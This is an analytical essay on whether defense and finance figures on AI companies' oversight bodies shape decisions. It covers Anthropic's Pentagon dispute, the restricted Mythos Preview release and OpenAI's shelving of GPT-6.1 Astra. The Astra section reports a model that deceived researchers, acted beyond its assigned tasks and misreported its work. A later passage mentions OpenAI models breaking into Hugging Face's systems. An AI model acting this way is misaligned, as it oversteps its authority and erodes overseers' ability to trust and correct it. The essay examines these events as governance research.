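Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported the early rulings, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the expected appeal. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin, in the San Francisco case, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

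Two of the three appeals judges in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly, as covering any supplier that could manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. The question, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They added that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate sabotage, not an open refusal to permit certain uses.

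Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law will stay in force unless the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic.

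The decision could also make safety oversight more expensive. Michael treated Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards as part of the danger, yet an oversight body that finds a flaw in a model will often want the company to change its safeguards. If the military already uses the model, the company's managers could now argue that a stricter safeguard would lose them government business. OpenAI's committee might face the same argument, since it can demand new safeguards at any time.

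### What Fontaine's presence changed

The Trust had no direct power over a contract with the government. The trustees could advise Amodei, and they could have pressured him through the directors they elect. In principle, Fontaine could have urged Amodei to accept or refuse Hegseth's terms, or shared what he knew about how the department was likely to react.

Fontaine isn't known to have taken a public position on the dispute or to have recused himself when the trustees discussed it. Recusing himself would have been reasonable, given his other posts, but it would also have removed the trustee who knew the most about the department from the discussion.

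Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of Fontaine's think tank, called the designation contradictory because the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’ Will Harm Both* (2026). A letter that the Foundation for American Innovation published on behalf of leaders in national security, business and other fields called the threatened designation "a category error." Scharre doesn't speak for Fontaine, but his remarks show that people in defense policy can disagree sharply with the Pentagon, so a board seat for someone in that field shouldn't be treated as a seat for the Pentagon.

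Anthropic refused the military's demands while Fontaine was a trustee, even though refusing did the company great harm. This counts against a simple theory of redirection, in which a defense expert on an oversight body makes the company give the military what it wants. But Amodei and the other managers appear to have made the decision. The refusal would be much stronger evidence of the Trust's independence if the managers had wanted to give in and the trustees had stopped them.

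Anthropic's loosening of its terms before the dispute deserves as much attention as the refusal. Selznick found the colleges' influence on the Tennessee Valley Authority in gradual changes to land policy that few people noticed at the time. Someone looking for redirection at Anthropic should therefore ask when the company made exceptions for national security customers, whether Fontaine had joined by then, and whether the trustees discussed the exceptions.

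The dispute also fits poorly with resource dependence theory. If Anthropic hoped that Fontaine's appointment in June 2025 would protect its relationship with the department, it was disappointed in less than nine months. A tie to the Washington defense establishment may help little when a cabinet secretary who distrusts that establishment makes the decision personally.

OpenAI agreed to a deal with the department, which, according to Brookings, turned to it after Anthropic refused. CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026) reports that the deal caused a backlash among technology workers and others in the industry. OpenAI said that its agreement permitted all lawful uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If that description is accurate, the companies disagreed less about the limits than about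 how a contract should protect them.

Nakasone was in a better position to affect OpenAI's deal than Fontaine was to affect Anthropic's refusal, because he sat on the company's board as well as its safety committee. No public account describes a vote by OpenAI's directors or a review by the committee, and Nakasone's opinion of the terms is unknown. Both companies had given a seat to someone from the defense world, but they responded to the same customer in opposite ways. Perhaps neither seat made a difference, or perhaps only Nakasone's did, because it came with a vote on company business. Two cases are too few to tell, particularly since Altman and Amodei might have made the same choices with no defense figures involved.

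### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic was still fighting the Defense Department in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, wrote that the company had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

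Several groups had a stake in the decision. Paying customers wanted the strongest model available, and investors wanted the revenue. Banks and their regulators feared attacks, but banks also wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems. On April 16, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). A limited release suited the banks well because they got the model before most potential attackers did.

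The trustees probably had no formal vote and would have had to rely on persuasion, because the model was better at hacking than its rivals and managers had little reason to justify their decision by comparison with those rivals.

The Financial Times reported that the trustees had encouraged Anthropic to limit the release, which is the clearest report of trustees taking part in any of these decisions. If they changed the managers' minds, the Trust achieved something important without using its legal powers, much as Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement would work.

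However, Amodei might have already decided to restrict the model before the trustees encouraged him to. He had good reasons of his own. A wave of attacks carried out with Claude would have been a disaster for a company that was about to sell shares, and the restriction drew attention to how capable the model was. The trustees deserve much more credit if managers first proposed a general release, or a shorter delay, and changed the plan after hearing from them.

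Even a documented intervention would fit two of the three hypotheses. Under the reach hypothesis, the trustees would have persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous product. Under the redirection hypothesis, they would have acted because hacking threatens banks and governments, which people like Fontaine have spent their careers thinking about. It would help to know whether the trustees had ever urged similar caution over a danger that worries few banks or defense officials, such as a model that misleads its own developers.

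Bernanke became a trustee about three months after the decision, although his background fits it even better than Fontaine's. His case is a warning against inferring influence from background. A former central banker might well have wanted to protect the financial system from Mythos, so a reader who knew only that he was a trustee in 2026 could easily credit him with doing so. If there is a connection, it is more likely that Anthropic's growing involvement with banks made someone like Bernanke more attractive as a trustee.

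The restriction on models of this class ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Organizations that already had access to Mythos Preview got a new version, Claude Mythos 5. Two months may have been enough for the selected organizations to fix their worst flaws and for Anthropic to build better safeguards. No public account describes what the trustees thought of the general release. Their advice on it would be more revealing than their advice in April, because by June the managers wanted to sell the model widely.

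### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That reason had little to do with banks or the military.

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help. Instead, it failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More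 Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Customers and investors had reason to want the release, but OpenAI could hold it back without much harm to itself. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set its schedule back by only weeks. Businesses are also reluctant to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The decision may have suited both sides, as it did when German companies with workers on their boards invested more.

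The Safety and Security Committee could have stopped the model, and OpenAI had said in 2024 that managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. So if managers were still planning a launch, the committee should have learned of the poor results at some point. But it isn't known to have reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra, recommended shelving it or voted on it. Jain, who works for OpenAI, gave the public explanation.

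The committee's part in OpenAI's training pauses earlier that summer is also unknown, though it could have asked for them because its mandate covers development too. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped certain advanced training for two weeks to improve its security and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28, after setting stricter requirements.

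The timing makes Christiano's appointment a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, even though the decision seems to fit the arrival of an alignment researcher. He joined the committee that same month and may have had time to attend one or two meetings, or none. OpenAI's researchers ran the tests, and they had already been tightening their requirements in August.

Deception and unauthorized actions are alignment problems, not mainly military or financial ones. If the committee helped stop the model, that would be modest evidence that Nakasone's presence had not narrowed the committee's attention to espionage and hacking. If Jain's team and Altman made the decision alone, it reflects well on OpenAI's managers but is little evidence about their overseers.

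The committee could also have influenced the decision without discussing the model. Jain's colleagues knew that Kolter's committee would see the results and could refuse a launch, so they may have decided that a model that deceived its testers wasn't worth defending to the committee. A committee with a real veto might therefore seldom need to vote, but a committee that managers ignored might also seldom vote. Outsiders can't tell whether managers cancelled a launch because they expected Kolter to refuse it or because they expected customers to complain.
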